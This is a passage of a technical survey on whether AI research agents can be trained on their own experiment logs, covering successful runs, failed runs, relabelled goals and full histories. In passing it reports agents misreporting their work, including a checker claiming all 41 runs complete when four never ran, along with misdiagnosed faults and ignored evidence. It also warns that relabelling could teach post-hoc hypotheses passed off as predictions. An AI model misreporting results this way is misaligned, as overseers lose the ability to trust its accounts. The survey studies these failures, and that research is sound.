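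Published research gives models few examples of reasoning about why an approach fails. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians' observation that mathematics papers rarely discuss why the obvious strategy fails, and argue that training data therefore lacks these discussions too. This makes records of human dead ends valuable, although Kaggle histories usually don't explain why an attempt failed.

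### What a model would learn by copying these logs

In the HumanEval log, the agent notes that SFT has plateaued and then runs more SFT. Fine-tuning a model on that log would make it more likely to ignore such conclusions.

In the trajectories that Lim and colleagues analysed, agents changed strategy only about once for every 48 pairs of consecutive training runs, and agents that trained anything averaged fewer than six runs each. A model that copied these agents perfectly would usually finish without changing strategy.

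Keeping only successful runs wouldn't remove the habit. The agent with the journal improved its model a great deal, so its log would pass most filters. In the gene experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but named the right fault in only 11. A filter that checked only for restored health would keep the nine logs with a wrong diagnosis.

The logs still contain good examples of fixing bugs, formatting data and tuning settings, which the agents did well. The argument applies mainly to imitation, because a model trained to predict outcomes can learn from a failure whether or not the agent did. But logs of 14 SFT variants would teach it little about reinforcement learning. Some methods rewrite failed logs before training to add the agent's missing response to the failure.

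A model that rarely changes course in response to evidence will have few examples of doing so in its own logs. Training it on logs from a teacher model that responds better to evidence could provide more of these examples.

### Do stronger agents behave differently?

The comparison in *TraceML* favours the humans, who had weeks to work while the agents had twelve hours, and who could borrow from each other's public notebooks. Some human dead ends are also missing because the public histories leave out private experiments. The main differences remained when *TraceML* counted only human versions that had been submitted and scored, but the agents' small model is still a serious limitation.

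That last objection applies less to the other studies. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their interventions, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found similar failures when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models are now well behind the best available.

Newer evidence suggests that stronger models respond better to failure. Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Research*, had nine models spend ten rounds looking for signals that rank shares by their future returns. The better-performing models were better at diagnosing failures and revising the direction of their search. However, general ability predicted early results much better than later gains. Across the eight models with an ability rating, that rating had a rank correlation of 1.00 with performance after three rounds and 0.48 with improvement from round three to round ten. Weaker models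 had more room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that on tasks where Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built systems, it took measurements before choosing a design and set its selection rules in advance. These habits are worth copying, but because they come from its successes, they are weaker evidence of how it handles a failing plan. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found that agents working on open scientific problems still accepted results despite contradictory evidence. In one case, an agent's own checker reported all 41 runs complete when four planned experiments had never been scheduled.

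The clearest improvement is in a physics test from *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026). Agents had to measure a material's thermal properties using a simulator that sometimes left out relevant physics, and give ranges they were 95% sure contained the true values. When physics was missing, Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true values 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra and Fable designed experiments in which the missing physics mattered less, for example by heating the sample gently.

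At its highest reasoning settings, Opus 5.5 gave ranges about as good as those GPT-6 Astra gave at its default setting. It reached them in a different way, however, and the Claude 5.5 models needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning to improve like this. If the improvement carries over to machine learning research, a developer could train a model on logs of its own high-effort work so that it responds to evidence at normal effort. But the physics tasks allowed only four new experiments each, so they don't show whether these models would abandon a strategy after days of work on it.

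## Does it help to train on the runs that succeeded?

Research agents have improved when trained on successful runs from a stronger model. The evidence on training a model on its own successful runs comes mainly from coding agents, where the gains are mostly small unless the model began with an obvious fault, such as writing commands in the wrong format.

### From 1,000 topics to 34,000 runs

Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, give a simple example of rejection sampling for research agents. (Both also worked on *ML-AutoResearch*, which uses a similar procedure.) Their teacher was GPT-5, and they worked in six steps:

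1. Generate tasks. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 machine learning topics. For each one it wrote a task and suggested a dataset, and a program searched for the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. If the search found no match, the program dropped the task, unless the task needed no data. GPT-5 then wrote the baseline code and the scoring script.
2. Check that the tasks run. A GPT-5 agent attempted each one. When something broke, the system chose at random between sending GPT-5 the error message and having it write the code again from scratch. After a fixed number of failures it discarded the task. About 500 tasks survived.
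3. Sample many runs. Cai and Behl aimed for 256 per task.
4. Filter. They kept a run if it contained at least one successful submission, and rejected any run longer than 48,000 tokens. About 34,000 runs remained.
5. Cut to length. Training used at most 32,000 tokens of each run.
6. Fine-tune. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to reproduce what GPT-5 had written.

In the last step, trainers normally mask the tool outputs, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to write them.

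The target was 256 runs for each of 500 tasks, or 128,000 runs in total, and the training set contains about a quarter of that number. Some of the missing runs failed because of faults in the computing cluster, which are unrelated to the quality of GPT-5's research.

The filter is weak because it requires a successful submission but not an improvement. A run on the leaf task that submitted only experiment 3, at 62%, would presumably pass. The filter mainly removes runs in which the agent never gets past debugging. Cutting runs to 32,000 tokens can also remove the submission that got a run accepted. A run of 45,000 tokens loses 13,000, which may include that submission if they come from the end.

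Other groups filter more strictly. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Marathoner*, used Kimi K3 as the teacher on long coding tasks and kept only the runs that passed every test. They point out that a passing run also shows that its task can be solved. This check is useful when a program has assembled the tasks and nobody has read them all.

### What the small models gained

Cai and Behl tested the trained models on MLGym's 13 tasks, with 64 runs per model. MLGym combines scores on different scales into one number, the area under the performance curve. Training raised that number by 9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 12% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The trained models did better than the original 4-billion-parameter model on nine of the 13 tasks. They did not improve on a task using the MS-COCO image collection, probably because the task's starter code is more complex than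 anything in the generated tasks.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain is research skill. The generated tasks use the same format as MLGym, with the same kinds of starter code, commands and submissions. A small model that often fails to submit anything valid could gain a lot just by learning the format. Cai and Behl acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects with a single benchmark, but note that their topics are much broader than MLGym's, which makes it less likely that the models only learned to handle its 13 tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by collecting runs in three scaffolds.

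Cai and Behl also did not test the parts of their procedure separately. A model trained on all of GPT-5's runs, including those with no successful submission, might have done just as well. The training set contains nothing from tasks that GPT-5 could not solve, so the small models got no examples of how to approach the hardest ones.

### Cutting a run after its best result

Another problem with keeping whole runs is that an agent may find its best solution halfway through and then spend hours making it worse. A model trained on the full log will learn to do both. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the steps after the best solution.

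Their rule gives each submission a score b between 0 and 1, which is its relative standing on the competition's private leaderboard. If no submission in a run reaches 0.4, they discard the run. Otherwise they find the first submission with the best score, b\*, and the average score of all the submissions after it, b̄. The relative decline is then

d = (b\* − b̄) / b\*

If d is greater than 0.05, they cut the log at the best submission. If it is smaller, or if there are no later submissions, they keep everything up to the last submission. In both cases they add a random number of further tool interactions, up to ten, stopping before the agent submits again.

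Suppose the leaf task were a Kaggle competition, the agent had submitted all eight experiments that produced a score, and the 86% from experiment 11 earned a standing of 0.70. No scored submission follows experiment 11, so d is zero. The rule keeps the log up to that submission, and perhaps part of the failed attempt at averaging in experiment 12.

Suppose the agent had then made three more submissions, with standings of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Their average is 0.55, so d = (0.70 − 0.55)/0.70 = 0.21, and the rule cuts the log after experiment 11. If the standings had been 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67, d would be only 0.03 and all three submissions would stay in the log.

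The rule removes only what an agent does after its best result, so it keeps the repairs in experiments 8 to 10, which a filter on single experiments would have thrown out. It also keeps experiments 1 to 7, including the tenfold increase in the learning rate, so the trained model still learns to imitate those dead ends. If 86% had earned a standing of only 0.35, Du and colleagues would have discarded the whole log, including the repairs.

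Where a log is cut also depends on the private leaderboard, which the agent can't see during the run. This makes the label harder to inflate by tuning, but the log may contain no sign that the agent had reached its peak. A model trained on trimmed logs will see fewer examples of decline, but it may not learn to recognise when a decline has started.

### How much MLExpert's supervised training added

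Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, first on general coding and tool-use logs and then on 636 runs by stronger models. GLM-5.2 produced 412 of these on machine learning competitions, and GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max produced the other 224 on tasks based on scientific papers. The training sequences could be up to 262,144 tokens long, so they could cover much longer stretches of work than Cai and Behl's.

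They measured the model after each stage on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions:

| Model | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9% |
| After general agent logs | 47.0% |
| After machine learning and science logs | 62.1% |

Reinforcement learning later raised the figure to 72.7%. Each percentage is an average over three evaluations. One competition counts for about 4.5 points, so the second stage added medals in roughly three more competitions. This increase is well outside the standard errors of about 1.5 points and accounts for more than 60% of the gain from supervised training.

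The experiment does not isolate the effect of the trimming rule, because Du and colleagues report no model trained on untrimmed logs, and the second stage also added new tasks and science runs and used eight passes through the data. The limit that Cai and Behl describe probably applies here too. The project had 288 competition tasks, but the 412 runs cover only 236 of them, presumably in part because the teacher never reached the quality threshold on the others.

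Du and colleagues provide better evidence than Cai and Behl that the model learned more than a format. They asked several models to write a program that gets a small, fixed model, GPT-4.1 nano, to solve problems from a mathematics contest. They then tested the programs on contest years that weren't used to design them. The original Qwen model's program solved 23.3% of the problems, and the program from the model after both supervised stages solved 38.1%. Each figure comes from a single program, and some of the improvement may be due to the general coding logs.

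### Why a model's own successes should teach it less

GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 already had the skill, and a weaker model learned some of it from their logs, so neither of these experiments is bootstrapping. If the same procedure worked on a model's own runs, the skill would have to come from something other than a stronger model.

A little mathematics shows where. Let π(τ) be the probability that the model produces the text in a run τ, and let p be the probability that it succeeds at the task. The symbol ∇ stands for the change to the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. When training begins, the average push that the model gets from its own runs is

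over all runs: average of ∇ log π(τ) = 0

over successful runs only: average of ∇ log π(τ) = ∇ log p

Training a model on all of its own runs doesn't change it, apart from random variation, because it already produces that kind of text about as often as it appears in the training data. Training on only the successful runs makes success more likely, but the only new information is whether each run passed the filter. A run from a stronger teacher model contains thousands of choices, many of which the weaker model would rarely have made.

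If the agent's success rate is zero, there are no successful runs to train on. Success labels in research are also often unreliable, because an experiment can beat the baseline by luck.

### Comparing the gains in coding agents

The closest tests come from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub bug reports and feature requests that an agent resolves by changing the code. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) trained Qwen2.5-Coder on both kinds of data. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own successes. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a similar experiment with GLM-4.6, a much more capable model. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the method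 on Qwen3.5-4B as a baseline.

| Model trained | Whose successful runs | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | The same, plus runs by the model this produced | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, simpler scaffold | Its own | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, simpler scaffold | Its own | 7.0% | 10.0% |
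| Qwen2.5-72B | Its own | 11.4% | 20.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | Its own | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Its own revised attempts | 44.2% | 46.8% |

The Qwen2.5-Coder results use one set of 300 tasks and the rest use another set of 500, so the gains matter more here than the absolute scores.

Qwen2.5-Coder did worse when it was trained on its own successful runs as well as the teacher's. After training on 491 teacher runs, the model made six attempts at each of 2,438 tasks and succeeded 868 times. The original model, trained again on both sets of runs together, solved 8.7% of the test tasks, compared with 15.3% when trained on the teacher's runs alone. The model's own successes outnumbered the teacher's by almost two to one, so they may have diluted the better examples.

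An agent's successful runs also come disproportionately from easy tasks. If it solves one task in 28 of 30 attempts and another only once, the training data will contain 28 examples of the easy task and one of the hard task. In the experiments with the simpler scaffold, the researchers kept at most two successful runs per task and preferred shorter ones. The two-run limit would make sense for research agents too, but the preference for short runs would often discard logs in which an agent recovers from a failure.

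Qwen2.5-72B gained the most from its own runs because its main weakness was writing badly formatted commands. Golubev and colleagues had it attempt 7,249 tasks ten times each, then trained it on the 6,548 successful runs, masking every turn that had caused a formatting error. Before training, the model could already solve 31.0% of the test tasks in at least one of ten attempts, so part of what it learned was to solve such tasks reliably. That share also rose, to 43.0%, after training. A model that already writes its commands correctly has less to gain from training on its own successes.

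The two more capable models gained less than three points each. With 500 tasks, a single score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone, so gains of this size are weak evidence. Light and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on its own attempts without removing the failures, and it solved 47.0%, slightly more than when it was trained on successful revisions. Those unfiltered attempts should have taught the model almost nothing, so the result gives some idea of how much the score can change for other reasons.

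Learning from a teacher didn't help this model much either. When Light and colleagues trained it on another model's critiques of its attempts, it solved 46.0%. But critiques describe what the model did wrong without giving it a complete run to copy, so this is not a fair test of teacher data.

### Human help inside the filter

*daVinci-Agency* goes too far in attributing GLM-4.6's improvement solely to the model's own exploration. The tasks came from sequences of changes that human programmers had made to real software. To filter its own solutions, GLM-4.6 compared each one with the human code. When a solution fell short, the model wrote feedback and the agent tried again, up to three times. Some of what the programmers knew could easily have reached the training data through that feedback.

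Filtering clearly mattered in a separate test with 1,181 tasks, where GLM-4.6 solved 61.8% of SWE-bench after training on filtered runs and 9.0% after training on unfiltered ones. *daVinci-Agency* attributes the difference to noise in the unfiltered data. Ordinary failures seem unlikely to do so much damage, because the model was copying its own behaviour and similar training did not harm Qwen3.5-4B. The unfiltered runs may have contained a particular fault that training made much more common.

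A research agent would need less of this human help, because a new method can be scored on held-out data without comparing it to a human solution. People or a stronger model would still have to supply the tasks and the scoring code.

### When the teacher is no better than the student

Teacher data doesn't always produce the larger gain. The GLM-4.6 runs also served as teacher data for weaker models. One of them, Qwen3-32B, rose from 28.0% to 29.2% on average over six scores from five benchmarks, while GLM-4.6 itself rose from 44.1% to 47.5%. The 239 runs may be enough to adjust a model's habits but too few to teach a weaker one new skills. A model may also learn more easily from text that resembles its own.

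The results also depend on which model produced the runs. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes generating coding runs with strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fine-tuning Qwen models on those runs. *daVinci-Agency* reports that GLM-4.6's SWE-bench score fell from 60.8% to 40.4% after it was trained on 66,000 of these Claude runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than GLM-4.6, and runs that would improve a weak model can evidently make a more capable one worse.

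A developer that already has the strongest available model can't train it to imitate a better one. On the hardest research tasks, the model may also have no successful runs of its own to learn from.

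## Can failed runs be used for training?

Training on failed runs has improved agents on coding, terminal and web tasks, sometimes almost as much as training on successful ones. There is much less evidence for research agents, because nearly all of these experiments used tasks with a clear test of success.

It matters whose failures they are. When a strong model fails, many of its steps are still better than a weak model's, so the weak model can gain by copying them. Because copying all of its own runs teaches a model nothing on average, a method for self-generated failures has to add something to the run, such as an explanation or a different goal. (Reinforcement learning can add a penalty.)

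### Keeping the good steps

About 61% of the 25,000 or so coding runs in the SWE-smith collection failed, and rejection sampling would discard all of them. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, checked 20 runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. They therefore filter steps instead of runs. A critic, Claude Sonnet 4, labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful, and the label sets a weight w_t in the usual formula for supervised fine-tuning:

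loss = −Σ_t w_t log π(h_t, a_t | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

The weight is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for every other step. The model still reads the harmful step and its consequences, so it can learn to repair the mistake without learning to make it.

In the leaf log, the critic might reject the tenfold learning rate in experiment 3 and the code that crashed in experiments 8 and 9. The model would still learn to resize the images and replace the output layer in response to the error messages.

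Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different mixtures of teacher runs and tested it on SWE-bench:

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| Both sets, nothing masked | 28.5% |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

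Training on failed runs alone produced about 90% of the gain that training on successful runs did, even with every mistake left in. A weak student model can evidently learn a lot from a strong teacher's failures, including how to use the tools and navigate the code.

The case for masking is weaker. Training on the best mixture beat training on successful runs alone by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but the mixture contained twice as many runs. The collection held nearly 10,000 successes, and training on all of them might have worked just as well. The extra data made the model more reliable but didn't increase the number of tasks it could solve, since both models solved 45.8% of the tasks at least once in seven attempts.

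The critic was not very accurate either. Compared with hand labels, it caught 28% of the harmful steps, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors may partly explain why masking steps in the successful runs lowered the score.

The critic's job would be harder in research than in coding. It was told to imagine the shortest correct path and compare each step with it, which is feasible for a bug with a known kind of fix. But nobody knows the shortest path to a better leaf classifier in advance. Experiment 4 was reasonable to try, but a critic that has read the whole log could easily call it a detour. *FailForge* (2026) argues that even in coding, individual faulty steps are hard to identify because feedback is sparse and an early choice can cause trouble much later.

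A simpler rule is to mask any turn that causes an error message. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou et al., 2026) used a version of this rule to train agents that analyse satellite data, a task closer to research than fixing bugs. Its 4-billion-parameter model reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for an untrained model eight times its size. But the paper also changed how the agent acts and added reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that masking alone helps. On the leaf log, this rule would mask the steps that caused the four crashes and keep experiment 3.

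### Copying failed runs whole

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, leaving the mistakes in. The runs were attempts at command-line tasks that the team had made from Stack Overflow questions and paired with automatic tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a different set of command-line tasks, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 16.1% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.5%.

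The larger student's score is surprisingly good. The student scored roughly 3.5% before training, and training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger agent than DeepSeek-V3.2, raised that to only about 15.5%. Training on the same number of successful DeepSeek runs raised it to 20.6%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the teacher inspects the relevant file or folder before acting. Such inspections preceded 14.1% of actions in DeepSeek's failed runs and 2.5% in Claude's successful ones. To test this explanation, they removed some of DeepSeek's turns from the training target. Removing relevant inspections lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while removing the same number of turns at random lowered it to 19.1%.

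The leaf agent ran experiments 8 and 9 without first checking the size of the images or the number of species. A student that copied the whole log would learn to skip such checks, along with learning the repairs. If the agent had checked first, its log would have been a better example, even if experiment 11 had then failed.

Failures still appear to be worth less than successes, run for run. In other tests by Yang and colleagues, 1,100 randomly chosen successes took the smaller student to 7.1%, about twice what it reached with 2,500 failures. For the larger student, 1,700 successful runs without error messages produced a score of 19.1%. (The tasks differed between these sets, so the comparisons are rough.)

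One of their results also counts against the common argument that messy logs help because they teach a model to recover from mistakes. They compared training on the shortest and the longest successful DeepSeek runs on the same tasks. The longest runs contained more errors to recover from (3.8 per run, compared with 2.7), but the larger student did slightly worse after training on them (12.7%, compared with 13.9%).

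### Learning what an action leads to

A model's own failed actions can teach it how its environment works. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposes a few alternatives to the expert's action, tries them and records the results, which nobody has to score.

They use these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict what the environment returns:

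loss = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action and s′ is the result. The model first learns to predict the observations, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves out of the training target, and then learns the expert's actions as usual.

In *self-reflection*, the model sees the expert's action, its own alternative and the result of each. It writes an explanation, c, of why the expert's choice was better, and then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action together:

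loss = −Σ log p(c, a_expert | s)

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models in eight environments, including an online shop, a travel planner and a simulated household. Both methods beat plain imitation of the experts in every comparison, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. Self-reflection raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate in travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%.

The explanations helped because the model had seen the consequences of the alternatives. When the same model learned from reasons it had written without trying any alternatives, its success rate in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Self-reflection raised the rate from the same 47.3% to 58.2%.

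World modelling could use all twelve leaf experiments, because a crash is also a result. Self-reflection could not use the log as it stands, because it contains no expert actions to compare with the model's own. If the log also showed an expert starting with a pretrained network, the model could compare the expert's result with its own crash in experiment 1 and explain the difference.

The experts supply much of the skill, so this isn't bootstrapping. It would also be slow in research. Trying another button in a web shop takes almost no time, but the experiments in Scientist World took about 13 minutes each on average, so trying three alternatives to each of the 25 experiments in an attempt would add about 16 hours. The immediate result of a research action is also often just a saved file, and the informative result comes many steps later.

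### Training on the agent's own account

Light and colleagues remove the expert. In their main method, the agent attempts a coding task, looks at the feedback and writes an account of what happened. It is prompted to include an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction and the situations where the lesson applies. The model is then trained only on the words of that account. The agent doesn't see the account in later attempts, so any improvement has to come from changes to the model itself.

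The account for the leaf log might read: "I made seven changes to the original network before trying a pretrained one. With few photographs, try a pretrained network first, and check the image size before running it." The model would train on those sentences, not on the code for experiment 3.

Training Qwen3.5-4B on its own accounts raised the share of SWE-bench tasks it solved from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. A difference of about one point could easily be noise, but the method was also much faster, reaching 49.0% after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach its score. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the original model solved 23.9% of tasks. Light and colleagues report 25.3% for GRPO and two different figures for their own method, 26.8% and 29.0%.

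The method worked equally well when the agent did not know whether its final solution had passed. That could be useful in research, where outcome labels are often unreliable. But the coding agent still had the output of tests it had run itself, and it probably learned much of what it needed to know from that output.

It is unclear why learning to explain would change how a model acts. Light and colleagues found that after ten updates, their method had made 32% of the correct recorded turns and 21% of the incorrect ones more likely, while GRPO had made about 45% of each more likely. GPT-6 Astra judged which turns were correct. The content of the explanations also mattered. When the prompt asked how the agent could have solved the task more directly, later attempts took 13% fewer turns.

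They also tried the method on individual tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. GRPO gets no signal when every attempt fails, because each one equals the group average. After 40 updates on their own accounts, the models solved one such task 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems. A model with a 1.75% success rate would fail 64 times in a row with probability

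(1 − 0.0175)^64 ≈ 0.32

so the original model may already have been able to solve the task occasionally. For the other task the probability is about 0.12.

The main danger in research is training on false explanations. Light and colleagues do not filter accounts for accuracy, and agents often misdiagnose their results, as they did with the artificial gene networks. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a separate agent writes up each failed research attempt from its finished files, without the failed agent's own account. Later agents read these records as shared memory. No model trains on them, but records written this way might be safer to train on.

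A correct explanation may not be enough either, since the agent that recorded its plateau in a journal kept using SFT. Training on such explanations might make the model act on them, but bug fixes are a poor test of this because they rarely require an agent to give up days of work.

### Changing the goal to fit the result

A run that fails at one task may be a good example of another. Hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017, uses such runs for training. *ARCHER* (2018) describes the method as rewriting failed attempts as successes at a different goal, which gives the learner a better balance of successes and failures. If a robot misses its target, training treats the place it reached as the target.

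*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) makes failed language model runs on web and tool tasks usable for training by replacing the original goal with one the run did achieve. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven and finds none cheap enough. The run failed, but it can still serve as a correct example of finding the cheapest of those seven suppliers. One language model writes the new goal, and a different one checks that the run achieves it. Of 3,000 failed web runs by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2,144 passed this check. Human judges considered 97% of a sample of these valid.

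Ding then trained several models and tested them on new web tasks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs, unchanged | 13.9% |
| Failed runs, with a note that they failed | 14.5% |
| Successful runs | 17.8% |
| Failed runs relabelled with random goals | 20.4% |
| Full method | 26.5% |

Giving a failed run a suitable goal helped far more than telling the model that the run had failed, which made little difference. But even training with random goals worked better than training on successful runs alone, so some of the gain must come from other parts of the method. The full version also includes the successful runs and adds a stage that trains the model to prefer the new goal to the old one. Without that stage, the model solved 24.0%.

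Relabelling is more reliable when a computer can work out the new goal exactly. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) applied it to ARC, a set of puzzles in which a program has to transform one coloured grid into another. If a program produces the wrong grids, those grids define a new puzzle that the program solves perfectly, so no judge is needed. The models trained on their own programs and on examples of repairing wrong ones. Over four rounds they learned to solve another 10% to 19% of the puzzles, depending on the model's size, and the best system eventually solved 52% of the public test set. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the idea, reached 15%.

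In the leaf log, a sensible new goal for experiment 3 would be "measure the effect of raising the learning rate tenfold", which the run does achieve, rather than "build a classifier that is 62% accurate". Rewriting the goals of experiments 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 in the same way would make them correct examples of how to run a test. The crashes are harder to reuse because they produced no measurement, and Ding also gained least from runs that failed through tool errors.

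A model trained on these relabelled logs would practise carrying out experiments but not choosing them, since someone wrote each goal after seeing the result. It could also learn to invent a hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as the original one, which makes chance findings look like confirmed predictions. Writing each new goal as a question to answer by measurement, rather than as a prediction that came true, would reduce this risk.

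### Training on the whole history

An older approach leaves the failures in order and trains a model on the full history, so that it learns how improvement happens. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, began by training ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many small tasks. They saved everything each program did, from its first random attempts to its best ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from everything before it:

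loss = −Σ_t log P(a_t | o_0, a_0, r_0, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

This is ordinary imitation, except that the history includes the rewards r and covers several attempts at the task. Because the actions improve over the history, the model can predict them well only by using what the earlier attempts imply about the next one.

In one test, the model had to find an invisible key in a dark room and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 combinations of positions, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000. With its parameters fixed, the model got better over repeated attempts at new combinations. A model trained only on expert play mostly didn't. In another dark room, Laskin and colleagues gave both models a record of mediocre play to start from. The expert-trained model stayed at about that level, while the other improved to nearly optimal play. Its input had to include two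 to four full attempts at once for it to learn this well.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee et al., 2024) found a similar benefit for language models in Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 39, a search might try 8 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 34, go back, and then find 8 × 5 − (3 − 2) = 39. Gandhi and colleagues trained one small model on 500,000 written-out searches like this, of which only 57% reached the target, and another on the best solution to each of the same problems. The model trained on searches solved 51% of new problems, and the model trained on the best solutions solved 26%.

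The comparison slightly favors the search model, because it could try many answers while the model trained on clean solutions had learned to give only one, although trying many is the skill in question. After further training on its own correct searches or with reinforcement learning, the search model also solved 36% of the problems that the original search programs had failed to solve.

Later work has extended both ideas. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) inserts steps from a known solution into failed searches, which makes them more useful but requires already having the solution. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) extends algorithm distillation from a few fixed actions to continuous movements, and *VLRLA* (2026) applies the idea to robots that adapt after deployment.

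*FC-SWE* (2026) is the version closest to a research agent. It uses reinforcement learning on pairs of coding attempts, and in the second attempt the model can see its failed solution and the feedback on it. After training, the model recovered from 19.0% of its first failures, compared with 12.6% for a model trained with retries in which it couldn't see the earlier failure.

For the leaf classifier, this approach would use all twelve experiments, in order and with their scores. Experiments 8 to 11 are the kind of history it needs, since each was a response to the one before. Experiments 1 to 7 are much less useful because, apart from the smaller batches in experiment 2, they are mostly unrelated changes, and the seventh makes no more use of earlier results than the third.

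Many research logs don't show an agent improving. Laskin and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning programs in the dark rooms until the programs had learned the task, so those histories were certain to show improvement. A research agent may not improve at all. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) argues that the critical choice is which mix of histories to train on, and that a filter should keep the moments that show an old belief is out of date. In a research log, those would be the points where a result overturned the agent's plan.

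Failed experiments also have to stay in the text the model is trained on. Du and colleagues' agent summarises its earlier messages when a run nears the limit of what the model can read, and training uses the summary instead of the original messages. If the summary leaves out a failed experiment, the model can't learn to take that experiment into account.

### From clear tests to research

A coding solution either passes its tests or fails, and a Countdown sum either reaches its target or doesn't, so a Countdown search is right to back out of a dead end. The leaf agent's results are less reliable. The one-point loss in experiment 6 may be chance, and a model trained on that history could learn to abandon good ideas because of random variation in scores.

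Laskin and colleagues also gave their model much more practice, with up to 1,000 attempts at finding something in a small room. An agent in Scientist World runs about 25 experiments, and nobody can list all the ideas it could try.

The results probably carry over to the practical side of research. Research agents edit code, read error messages and inspect files much as coding agents do, and the repairs in experiments 8 to 10 could have come from a coding log. There is much less reason to expect a model to learn when to give up on an idea, because the experiments in which models learned something similar used small environments with exact feedback.

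The closest evidence from machine learning itself comes from Du and colleagues, whose model improved after training on runs that included their early dead ends. But they did not train a second model on the same runs with the dead ends removed. That comparison would be fairly easy to run, since the logs already exist. It should measure how often each model changes direction after a bad result, as well as how many medals it wins.

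## Can the logs teach a model to predict which experiments will work?

Although a model shouldn't learn to imitate a dead end, it can still learn to predict results from one, because the log contains both the proposed experiment and its measured result. All twelve leaf experiments are therefore usable for prediction, including those that crashed.

For experiment 9, the input would be the script and a description of the data, and the target would be the error about the number of species. But an error like this only shows whether the script works, not whether the idea behind it does. Experiment 8 crashed because the images were the wrong size. A model that learned from that crash that pretrained networks fail on leaves would be wrong, as experiment 11 shows.

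The idea is older than research agents. In 2022, Chen, Song and colleagues introduced OptFormer, a transformer trained on logs of hyperparameter tuning, which pair settings with scores. *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer* (2022) extended it, and *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) supplies data for newer models of this kind. Tuning logs are better suited to predicting the results of experiments 3 and 11, which change a number, than of experiment 7, which removes duplicate photographs. Predicting the results of arbitrary changes to a program requires a model that can read code.

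### Half a million programs

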